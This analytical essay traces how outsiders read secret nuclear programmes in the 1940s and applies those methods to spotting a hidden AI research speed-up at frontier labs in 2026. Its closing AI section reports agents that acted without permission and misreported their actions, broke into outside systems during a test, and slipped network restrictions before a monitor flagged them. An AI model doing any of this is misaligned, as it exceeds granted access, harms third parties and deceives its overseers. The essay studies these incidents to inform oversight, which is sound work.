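The most revealing newspaper article about the project appeared in the *Cleveland Press* on 13 March 1944. John Raper, who wrote it after a holiday in New Mexico, described a "Forbidden City" at Los Alamos, where the Army was designing the bomb. He gave the town's approximate location and a population of 5,000 to 6,000. He described armed guards, reports of tremendous explosions, and workshops where no mechanic finished a whole device. He named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article in full.

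A reader who suspected nothing could have concluded that the Army was developing a secret weapon and that a physicist was leading the work. Raper could not say what the weapon was, but he passed on local guesses that it was poison gas, a new explosive or a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Oppenheimer's name was the best clue, because a physicist abroad would have known that he was a theorist and that gas and ordinary explosives were work for chemists. TIME had already reported that atom-smashing research had become secret at the University of California, where Oppenheimer was a professor.

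The censors stopped TIME from following Raper's article with one about atom smashing on the West Coast, which might have led readers to connect the two. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The head of security at Los Alamos thought nobody could have prevented the leak, because Raper had probably combined gossip from Santa Fe with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. Wellerstein finds no sign that the Axis powers made much use of the article, and it is not known to have reached Moscow.

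Oak Ridge and Hanford were much larger and harder to hide. According to the Nuclear Museum, Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran Hanford, asked newspapers not to write about it and promised them the story when the secret came out. But construction workers and neighbours could see the sites. At its peak in 1945, Oak Ridge used around 300 megawatts of electricity, roughly one per cent of American output, mainly to run the magnets and pumps that separated uranium.

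Heavy electricity use was not unique to uranium work, because smelters making aluminium for aircraft also needed enormous amounts. One of the largest was only about 25 miles from Oak Ridge. But a smelter ships out trainloads of metal, while Oak Ridge took in large quantities of supplies and had no visible product. Anyone living nearby could have found that strange, and someone who knew the MAUD report's plan for a separation plant could have explained it.

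Hanford made plutonium in reactors. A reactor produces about one megawatt of heat for each gram of plutonium it makes per day, so the plant needed a large river for cooling. By early 1945 it had three reactors, each designed for 250 megawatts. Their combined heat would have warmed the Columbia River by only about 0.05°C once mixed with the full flow, too little for anyone downstream to notice. The choice of site was more visible, but an isolated place with a big river and plenty of electricity would have suited many industries.

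In April 1942 Soviet intelligence asked its New York officers whether the Americans had moved from the laboratory to the factory. A year later Moscow could have found the answer in the building sites, if it had known what they were for. There is no good evidence that it recognised them from the outside.

### The Soviet orders for uranium

In early 1943 the Soviet Union began trying to buy uranium in the United States, where its purchasing commission was already ordering war supplies under Lend-Lease, the American aid programme for the Allies. The dates and amounts come mainly from the House Un-American Activities Committee's *Hearings Regarding Shipment of Atomic Material to the Soviet Union* (1950) and from a 1948 statement to the committee by Hermann Rosenberg, the New York broker who handled the orders.

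| Request in 1943 | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | About 220 pounds each of uranium oxide and uranium nitrate | A Denver company shipped 200 pounds of oxide and 220 of nitrate on 23 March |
| Late January | 25 pounds of uranium metal | Export licence granted; Groves believed that nobody supplied it |
| March–April | Several tons of compounds, reduced to 500 pounds each of oxide and nitrate | The Denver company withdrew; the broker said that a Canadian supplier filled the order |
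| August | Another 10 to 15 tons of compounds | No sale through the broker |

Groves told the committee that American industry had used more than 100 tons of uranium oxide a year before the war, and makers of glass and pottery were among the buyers. On 26 January 1943 the War Production Board issued Order M-285, which stopped those industries from using it. A reader of the order might have wondered who wanted the uranium instead, although wartime restrictions on materials were common.

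The Soviet commission said it needed uranium compounds for military medicine and uranium metal for hardening gun barrels. One witness said uranium appeared near the end of lists of 30 or 40 unimportant chemicals, and he guessed the commission hoped nobody would read that far.

If uranium had still been just a pigment, the Americans would have had no reason to deny an ally a few hundred pounds, so refusing the orders would have suggested that they needed it for something important. Groves testified that stopping the first shipment "would tip off the Russians" and make people in Washington curious. Letting it go did little harm. The shipment contained about 125 kilograms of uranium, six times what Kurchatov's laboratory started with that April, but only about one eight-hundredth of the 100 tons he told Molotov he needed.

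His explanation may be partly hindsight. In a 1946 letter he said only that his staff had tried to stop the shipment and gave up because the deal was already complete. He gave the fuller version in December 1949, three months after the first Soviet test, when a former Army major was publicly claiming that wartime officials had helped the Russians get uranium. He also could not establish whether his own organisation had approved the shipment in advance.

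Groves used the next Soviet orders to look for uranium himself. He approved an export licence for 1,000 pounds of uranium compounds because he believed none was available and wanted to know if the Russians could find a supply he had missed. He said he would have stopped any shipment of these. He was willing to let the Russians have 25 pounds of uranium metal because his own people had not yet managed to make it, and a successful supplier could have shown them how.

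The plan probably failed. Groves said that nobody had filled the 1,000-pound order. Rosenberg said that after the Denver company withdrew, a Canadian supplier shipped the full amount from Port Hope, Ontario, to the Soviet representative in Montana. The committee found no shipping record, but Rosenberg gave precise dates and a licence number. Groves and Rosenberg could both have been honest, because the Soviet buyers told Lend-Lease at one point that they could not find a supplier, and Groves may never have heard that they found one in Canada.

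The Soviet buyers therefore learned something whatever Groves did. They obtained the first few hundred pounds fairly easily, but in August a dealer told Rosenberg that it was no longer allowed to quote prices for uranium. Uranium had recently been used to colour pottery, so this restriction suggested that the government had taken control of the supply. In Moscow, the news could only have confirmed what the stolen documents already showed.

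The orders also gave the Americans evidence of Soviet interest in uranium. At the hearings, the committee's counsel argued that the orders proved the Russians knew about the American project by February 1943. The Russians did know, but the orders alone do not prove it, because Soviet scientists needed uranium for the research Stalin had ordered the previous September.

### The fogged film

The first atomic test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, left physical evidence that censors could not remove. Radioactive dust drifted more than 1,000 miles and got into river water that a mill in Vincennes, Indiana, used to make cardboard. Kodak packed X-ray film in the cardboard, and dark spots appeared on the unexposed film.

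Julian Webb, a physicist at Kodak, published an explanation of the spots in the *Physical Review* in 1949. Kodak had had trouble with radium in its packaging before, but radium gives off alpha particles and remains radioactive for centuries. The new contamination gave off beta particles and lost half its radioactivity in about a month. Webb concluded that it was probably cerium-141, a fission product with a half-life of about 32 days.

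People could notice the spots on the film without suspecting a bomb, and a physicist could identify the cause by measuring the radiation. Spontaneous fission in natural uranium is far too rare to contaminate cardboard like this, so the only plausible source was recent fission on a large scale. But the evidence came too late to reveal the project, because the mill produced the contaminated cardboard in August 1945, just as the bombing of Hiroshima made the weapon public.

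The film is not known to have reached Moscow, and Stalin's agents had probably already told him that a test was coming. A foreign laboratory would have had to examine the film quickly, because less than two per cent of the cerium-141 remained after seven months. American aircraft later collected fission products from the air deliberately, and in 1949 their samples revealed the first Soviet test.

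## Other attempts to read a rival's programme from outside

People remember Flerov because he was right about the United States. If another physicist had noticed a gap in the journals and warned of a bomb that nobody was building, historians would have had little reason to write about it. So we can learn little from Flerov's success alone about how reliable this kind of inference is. Other countries also had to judge a rival's programme from outside in the 1940s, and several misjudged it.

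### Peierls and the German lecture lists

Rudolf Peierls, whose calculation with Otto Frisch had started the British project, also looked for a German one. He describes the search in *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, an extract from an interview held by the American Institute of Physics. Early on, British intelligence officers asked him through an intermediary how they could discover what Germany was doing. He suggested finding out whether likely physicists had left their universities or were receiving many visitors, and sent a list that began with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist. The officers replied that this was odd, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him leaving the country. Peierls was horrified that they knew so little, and later decided to see what he could learn from publications.

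Rudolf Peierls searched German journals and lecture lists in 1941 and 1942 with help from Klaus Fuchs, who was by then a Soviet spy. Every semester the *Physikalische Zeitschrift* listed the physics lectures at each German university. Peierls thought these lists were hard to fake, because people at a university would notice if the journal announced lectures that nobody gave. Nearly all the German physicists were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A British or American list would have looked very different, because war research had taken so many physicists away from teaching.

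Peierls therefore had a comparison that Flerov's account lacks. He knew how university physics changed when a country put its physicists to work on the war, and he could see that this had not happened in Germany. A name on a lecture list also has fewer possible explanations than a missing paper. But a professor who lectures can also do secret research, and the lists did not cover the engineers who would build a separation plant. The lists were good evidence against a project that employed most of the country's physicists full-time, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

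Peierls then looked for exceptions. Heisenberg was not lecturing, and a student in Leipzig who had written a paper on a subject close to Heisenberg's interests thanked another professor, Friedrich Hund. Heisenberg did give a formal lecture in Vienna, but it contained nothing new. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something". He also noted who was writing summaries of papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal, the *Physikalische Berichte*. One of them was Karl Wirtz, who was working on the German uranium project. Peierls did not find everyone on the project. His main impression was that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

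He was right. In June 1942 German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources available. According to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the government then abandoned the bomb project. Reactor research continued, with Heisenberg as a leading figure.

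Peierls's account has the same weakness as Flerov's. He was speaking long afterwards and knew the outcome, so he may have remembered his conclusion as firmer than it was. AIP's *Oral history interview with Rudolf Ernst Peierls* (1985), probably the same interview, dates from more than forty years after the search.

### Why the Allies still feared a German bomb

General Groves did not treat the question as settled. A lecture list covers one semester, and Germany could have started a large project in the next. According to The New York Review of Books, he had only hints, many of them disquieting. For example, Germany was known to be accumulating heavy water.

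Heavy water was a real sign of nuclear research but did not show how far the research had got. A heavy-water reactor could have made plutonium, but Germany did not have a working one. When Heisenberg said in August 1945 that the heavy-water business could not produce an explosive, his colleague Paul Harteck answered, "Not until the engine is running", meaning the reactor.

The Allies also had good reason to prepare for a German bomb even if they thought one unlikely. Suppose that losing a race to Germany would have been 50 times as bad as racing unnecessarily. Racing would then have made sense if the chance of a German bomb was greater than one in 50. Some of what looks like overestimation was precaution, although many American physicists did believe that Germany was ahead.

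In the autumn of 1943 Groves created the Alsos Mission, a small group of soldiers and scientists who were to follow the advancing armies and find out what Germany had done. According to Big Think, its first big success came at Strasbourg in November 1944. Papers found in Rennes and Eindhoven had pointed to the city as a centre of atomic research, and Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash rounded up several German physicists there who were disguised as medics. They revealed nothing when questioned, but the physicist Samuel Goudsmit went through their papers and found that Germany had no bomb and was still experimenting with reactors. In the spring of 1945 the mission took apart the last of these reactors, at Haigerloch in southern Germany, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

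The discovery at Strasbourg came about two years and five months after the advice to Speer. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton counts the wartime effort against Germany as a success. It did arrive at the right answer, but only after Allied troops had reached the laboratories. Even then, some people continued to overestimate the German programme. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) wrote that Heisenberg had been "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him, but the German physicists' own conversations contradict this.

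### What Germany and Japan made of the American silence

Gregory Breit and his colleagues had withheld their papers mainly to keep them from Germany. German physicists were well placed to notice the missing papers, since Otto Hahn had discovered fission and was still publishing on it. The best evidence of what they knew comes from secret recordings the British made of ten German nuclear scientists held at Farm Hall, an English country house, from July 1945 to January 1946.

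Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published no work on uranium fission since January 1940. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes this as a sign that Hahn recognised the silence, at least in retrospect. Hahn's date was too early for the American journals, because the *Physical Review* was still printing fission papers in 1941. He also remembered a Russian paper on spontaneous fission, probably Flerov's. There is no evidence that Hahn drew any conclusion from the silence during the war.

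The others recalled a few more signs of American interest. Two American collaborators had sent Hahn scientific material until 1940. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had received a letter that year from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes with General Electric. Heisenberg had an informant in Switzerland who followed discussions of uranium at Paul Scherrer's institute and once reported that the Americans had built a heavy-water plant. This was at least nearly true, since the Manhattan Project converted a plant in British Columbia and built three in the United States. Walther Gerlach, who administered the German research from the end of 1943, said all the information he got about enemy work had been "absurd".

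None of this prepared them for the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg did not believe "a word of the whole thing", and Hahn had thought a bomb was twenty years away. German physicists had told their own government that they could not make one in time, and they believed they were ahead of everyone else. The American silence was weak evidence of a bomb they considered almost impossible, so, like the sceptical Soviet officials and unlike Flerov, they had little reason to take it seriously.

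At least one person in the German government asked Heisenberg whether the Americans might have a bomb, but Heisenberg gave two versions of the conversation on successive days. In the first, a man from the Foreign Office told him that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and Heisenberg replied "with complete conviction" that it was impossible. In the second, a senior SS official asked him in July 1944 whether the Americans could make a bomb, and he said it was absolutely possible. The first version is easier to believe, because the second made him look wiser after Hiroshima.

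German intelligence was still asking about the American work in early 1945. In February, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover reported that Germany had sent questions to an agent whose radio station the FBI secretly controlled. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories handled large quantities of uranium, how those laboratories protected people from neutrons, and how they coated uranium rods. Wellerstein thinks the questions came from someone trying to build a reactor. The Germans did not ask about enrichment, and the reactors already running at Hanford used graphite, which German scientists had wrongly rejected. The Soviet question of April 1942, whether the work had reached the factory, was much better for judging how close the Americans were to a bomb.

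The Germans also faced deception. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, describes one case in a comment on Wellerstein's article. In June 1944 Groves learned that American officers had caught some German agents on arrival. His security staff wanted to tell Berlin that the United States was doing nothing on atomic energy. Groves thought a small effort would be more believable than none, so the message named a few university scientists unconnected to the project. Wellerstein replied that a better organised German service would have asked what Enrico Fermi was doing, which is the question that missing names should prompt.

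The conversations at Farm Hall are an incomplete guide. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the Allies transcribed only what they considered important, and most of what they transcribed survives only in English translation. Some of the prisoners may have suspected that the British were listening. Kurt Diebner, who led a separate research group, said almost nothing about the Allied project, and German intelligence may have withheld information from the physicists, as the Soviet services did with the MAUD report.

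Much less is known about Japan. In 1943 a committee of physicists advising the Japanese navy concluded that even the United States probably could not build a bomb during the war. It is unclear whether they had noticed the silence in American journals or whether it would have changed their minds. One of Wellerstein's readers told him about a Japanese documentary on what Japanese intelligence knew. According to their exchange, Japan assessed the American work in 1943 and again in 1945, when it concluded that the Americans were not enriching uranium. It also noticed odd behaviour by the 509th, the air unit that later dropped the bombs. Wellerstein wanted to see the original sources, and without them these claims are unverified.

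### A Soviet bomb expected in 1953

After the war the United States did not doubt that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb project, but it needed to estimate when the project would succeed. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates took on the job, and many of its analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project. According to Steury, they hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, with some help from spies. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly during the war, and by March 1948 CIA officers abroad were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The silence confirmed the analysts' assumption that the Soviet Union was hiding its work, but they could not tell from it when the work would be finished.

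American analysts' estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb became more precise and less accurate. In October 1946 they expected one between 1950 and 1953, and called any such forecast "at best educated guesswork". In December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive), sent to President Truman in July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. British intelligence had forecast January 1951, which was closer than mid-1953 but still too late.

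The analysts erred mainly because they underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, which contained 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. The analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and did not know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining new deposits in the Urals.

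They did have evidence that the surveys were misleading. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the factory was making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium metal a day. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, at least 70 times the American production rate. Calcium of that purity is used to extract uranium metal from its ore, and so much of it had no other plausible use. Shipping papers showed that three railway wagons of it left in July for Elektrostal, where German specialists were producing uranium. Wartime aerial photographs of the factory supported the engineer's account.

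That much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts calculated that this would suit two large plutonium reactors, but they decided that Soviet reserves could not support such a project, so they discounted the calcium evidence. Yet they estimated the reserves at 2,200 tons of uranium, enough for about three years at that rate, and a first bomb needed far less.

The dates suggest that the American project was quite a good timetable for the Soviet one, though Steury also blames the analysts for using it that way. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just started a small reactor, as Fermi had in December 1942, and calculated that it could not have a bomb before January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946. The Americans had taken about two years and seven months to get from their first reactor to their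 first test, and the Soviet Union took two years and eight months. With the right starting date, the American timetable would have been about a month off. The forecast went badly wrong when the analysts allowed several more years for the shortage of ore.

The CIA also looked for the wrong material. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, it knew that the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale but did not know that the Soviets were producing plutonium in a graphite reactor. The Germans had made the same mistake about Hanford.

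The office also gave the subject little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to atomic energy, and it was busy with Berlin and the Italian elections. Its analysts did not know how much Soviet spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. American policy may have assumed an even later date for a Soviet bomb than the analysts did. In a foreword to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), Colonel Raymond Franck writes that the policy of containment implied the Soviet Union was about a decade from a usable weapon, so the test came at least five years too early for Western comfort.

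### How aircraft caught the test

The United States detected the test itself almost immediately. Burr (2009) traces the detection system to September 1947, when Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, made the Army Air Force responsible for detecting foreign atomic explosions. An interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the test.

On 3 September, five days after the test, a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected dust on filters, and technicians found that the filters were radioactive. This was the network's 112th alert, and the other 111 had natural causes, so an alert alone was very weak evidence of a bomb. According to Foreign Policy, the CIA first reported the finding to Truman on 9 September, as "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific that it could not yet explain.

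More evidence soon separated this alert from the rest. The Americans sent up more flights and warned the British, who collected samples north of Scotland. The US Navy, which had been testing rainwater in Alaska and Washington, D.C., since April, also found fission products. Chemists at Los Alamos and a private company, Tracerlab, analysed the samples separately.

The chemists could tell how old the debris was because fission products decay at different rates. If two of them have half-lives T₁ and T₂, the ratio of the first to the second after t days is:

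ratio at time t = starting ratio × 2^(−t(1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

Barium-140 has a half-life of about 13 days and cerium-141 has a half-life of about 32 days, so the amount of barium relative to cerium halves roughly every three weeks. Chemists know the starting ratio from their own bombs and reactors, so they can calculate how long ago the explosion happened. The Los Alamos group estimated that the samples were probably a month old or less. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. The debris also showed that the bomb had used plutonium surrounded by uranium.

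A panel of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer supported these findings on 20 September. The same day, the CIA's analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Stalin had wanted to keep it secret and did not know the Americans could detect it.

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October that the forecast had been wrong by only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimates. The chairman then read out the most probable date, which was wrong by nearly four years.

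### What the cases can and cannot show

The table includes Flerov for comparison. Each delay runs from an event or decision to when the outsider recognised it. Where the outsider was mistaken, it runs from when the true situation arose to when the mistake was corrected.

| Outsider and target | Signal | Conclusion | Truth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flerov on the United States, 1942 | Missing papers | Secret weapon work | Correct | About 4 months after the decision to expand the project |
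| Peierls on Germany, 1941–42 | Lecture lists and journals | Some work, but no crash programme | Correct | Little or none |
| Allied leaders on Germany, to 1944 | Heavy water and German expertise | A German bomb might be close | False alarm | About 2 years 5 months |
| Germany on the United States | Missing papers, letters and rumours | No bomb was near | Miss | About 3 years 8 months |
| Japan on the United States | Unclear | No bomb during the war | Probable miss | About 3 years 8 months |
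| CIA on the Soviet Union, 1949 | Ore surveys and other intelligence | Bomb most likely in mid-1953 | Miss | Forecast nearly 4 years too late |
| US Air Force on the Soviet test, 1949 | Fission products in the air | A bomb had exploded | Correct | 5 days to the first sample, about 3 weeks to confirmation |

That makes three successes, three misses and one false alarm, though the count depends on the scoring. Someone who accepted Hillenkoetter's argument would judge the CIA's forecast much closer to a success. If the Allies were only insuring themselves against a German bomb, theirs was not a false alarm.

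Even if these seven cases were independent trials of one method, three successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 82 per cent for the true success rate. They are not independent, because Germany and Japan both misjudged the same American project, and Peierls and the Allied leaders were judging the same German one. They also do not test one method, because Flerov asked whether a programme existed, Peierls how large one was, the CIA when one would succeed, and the Air Force whether a bomb had already exploded.

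Selection is a worse problem, and more cases of the same kind would not cure it. Let p be the share of all alarms that are right, r the chance that historians record a right one, and w the chance that they record a wrong one. Then:

share of recorded alarms that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)w)

If only one alarm in five were right, and historians recorded 90 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, then 82 per cent of the recorded alarms would be right (0.18/(0.18 + 0.04)). Nobody knows the real values, and nobody has counted the readers who saw a quiet field of research and correctly thought nothing of it. The Air Force is the exception, because it recorded every alert, including the 111 that came to nothing.

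Peierls and the Air Force both succeeded, and both could compare what they saw with a known case. Peierls knew how the war had emptied British physics departments, and the American chemists knew what debris from their own bombs contained. The CIA could also compare against the American timetable, but it did worse when it gave more weight to an assumption about ore. Seven cases are too few to rule out coincidence, and Flerov reached the right answer without mentioning any such comparison.

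## What the same kinds of evidence would show about a secret AI speed-up

Peierls and the Air Force could compare what they saw with a known case, and since November 2026 there has been one in AI too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let independent researchers study its internal data, and they concluded that the company was improving its models much faster than before. Anthropic had already disclosed part of this, so the speed-up was not secret, but we can still use it to check how much of a real speed-up an outsider could have seen.

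### What there is to detect

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. A secret AI acceleration, or speed-up, is a large rise in the speed of a lab's AI progress that the lab does not disclose. Its size is a ratio:

acceleration = current rate of improvement / earlier rate of improvement

A lab with an acceleration of 2 makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

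More chips or better researchers could speed up a lab, but much of the concern is about internal deployment, a lab's use of a model in its own work before or without public release. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research describes an extreme case in which a lab whose biggest advances now come from a few dozen people could run thousands or millions of copies of a system that does research as well as they do. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that each generation of models might then speed up work on the next by enough to outweigh the extra effort that further improvements tend to need.

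The evidence from Anthropic is of a smaller change. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

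METR's estimate depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called that number very uncertain too.

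### Silence

Physicists published more than a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so Flerov knew what a normal year looked like. There is no such baseline for frontier labs, because they withhold much of their research even in ordinary times. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year below 20 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI did not disclose how the model differed from earlier ones, what data it was trained on or what each solution had cost.

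A lab making ordinary progress would also have reason for this secrecy, because it would want to protect its methods from competitors. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

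Silence about research is therefore very weak evidence of a secret speed-up. Suppose the probability that a lab stays silent is 0.95 if it has a speed-up and 0.90 if it does not. By the rule used for Flerov, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so silence would raise a reader's estimate of the probability of a speed-up from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. In the 1942 example, by comparison, the missing papers were 4.5 times as probable under a weapon programme as under a move to other war work.

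More specific absences could still be informative. A researcher who suddenly stops after publishing every few months is better evidence than one who has published little since joining a lab years ago. The evidence would be stronger if several people at different labs stopped publishing on one subject, such as training models to do AI research, while their labs kept publishing on neighbouring subjects. The neighbouring subjects would serve as the control that Flerov did not mention. Even then, a reader could conclude only that the labs considered the subject valuable. Gregory Breit's committee, for example, withheld papers on plutonium long before anyone had a programme to make it.

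A missed release is harder to interpret. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but did not. Without further information, an outsider might have guessed that OpenAI was keeping a powerful model for its own research, but OpenAI said it did not release the model because of poor results in safety tests.

The best absence to watch for would be a gap in figures that a lab has promised to publish. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would regularly release measures of how much AI contributes to its research, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Suppose a lab would skip a promised figure half the time if it were hiding a speed-up and one time in ten otherwise. The likelihood ratio would be 5, and a missing figure would raise the reader's probability of a hidden speed-up from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. This gap could have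 an innocent explanation too, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and lawyers often advise companies in that position to say less.

### Insiders

The Soviet Union learned far more from people inside the bomb projects than from scientific journals. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, insiders are still the most likely source of leaks in any secret project. People inside AI labs spoke out in 2026, but mostly about danger, which is only loosely related to how fast research is moving.

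The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. In tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and it did not always report accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was also better than its predecessor at complex tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems spoke to the newspaper on the record, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so the disclosure was at least partly authorised. The public learned of the problem shortly before the planned release, but did not learn how long OpenAI had known about it. Readers also could not tell from a description of one model how fast OpenAI's research was going.

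Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned earlier that month. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Something had clearly alarmed him, but it could have been how capable the models were, how badly companies controlled them or how quickly they were improving. Insiders can also be sincerely mistaken, as Clarence Hiskey was in 1942 when he told his friend that the Germans were far ahead and that his own laboratory was about to test a bomb.

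Stolen documents might not settle the question either. The MAUD report gave a figure for the critical mass that Soviet physicists could recalculate, but an outsider can't calculate the speed of research from first principles. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with frequent help from its researchers, and still found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. A spy who copied the same files would have passed on the same uncertainty, with no researchers to ask about it.

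If many people know about a speed-up, the absence of any leak is also evidence. Let n be the number who know and q the chance that any one of them reveals it within a year. If they act independently:

probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1 per cent, the probability of at least one leak in a year is 18 per cent if 20 people know and 87 per cent if 200 do. A year without leaks would therefore be fairly strong evidence against a speed-up that 200 people knew about, but would mean little if only 20 did. Both the 1 per cent figure and the independence of each person's decision are assumptions. Independence is doubtful because employees who expect to become rich when their company sells shares have a common reason to keep quiet. The calculation also leaves out whether a leak would be believed, and Beria had the MAUD report for a year without trusting it.

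### Break-ins and data centres

Some of OpenAI's models left traces outside the company in 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, noticed an intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had likely broken in during a cybersecurity test.

The other intrusion took about three months to come out, rather than a few days. An OpenAI model entered an Australian government portal in June, and the government learned of it in September. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes the target as a database of the country's health system. These delays occurred even though both intrusions affected somebody else's computers, which faster research inside a lab's own data centre need not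 do.

In a third incident, on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system took 15 minutes to flag an agent that had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later and disclosed the incident on 25 September. All three incidents are evidence that OpenAI was running capable agents, but it would have run them with or without a speed-up.

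Data centres are harder to hide than software, and an outsider can estimate their size from construction and electricity use. But their size doesn't reveal how efficiently a lab uses them. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Someone watching only Anthropic's data centres would therefore have had no reason to suspect an acceleration. They also could not see how a lab divides its chips between customers and research. In May 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting chips might be a better sign. If algorithms improve quickly, each chip can do more valuable work, so companies will pay more for it. Prices did seem to be rising, but growing demand from customers would raise them too.

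### Results from unreleased models

A lab can reveal what a hidden model can do by publishing the model's work. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. It then said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems in less than a month of training. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

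Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever sent it, as Isaak Kikoin's group could check the stolen work on diffusion. The first checks found some mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step.

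It is much harder to check how the model produced the proofs. OpenAI said nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. But it did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can repeat the results with the model.

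Even if every proof is correct, the manuscripts show only how capable the model was in October 2026, whereas a speed-up is a change in how fast capability rises. Measuring that change would require several models with known dates and scores on the same test. School problems and open research problems have no common scale, so we can't calculate a rate from OpenAI's progress between an Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 and hundreds of claimed research results fifteen months later, though it looks fast. "Less than a month of training" refers only to the last stage of the work, not the time OpenAI spent developing the method.

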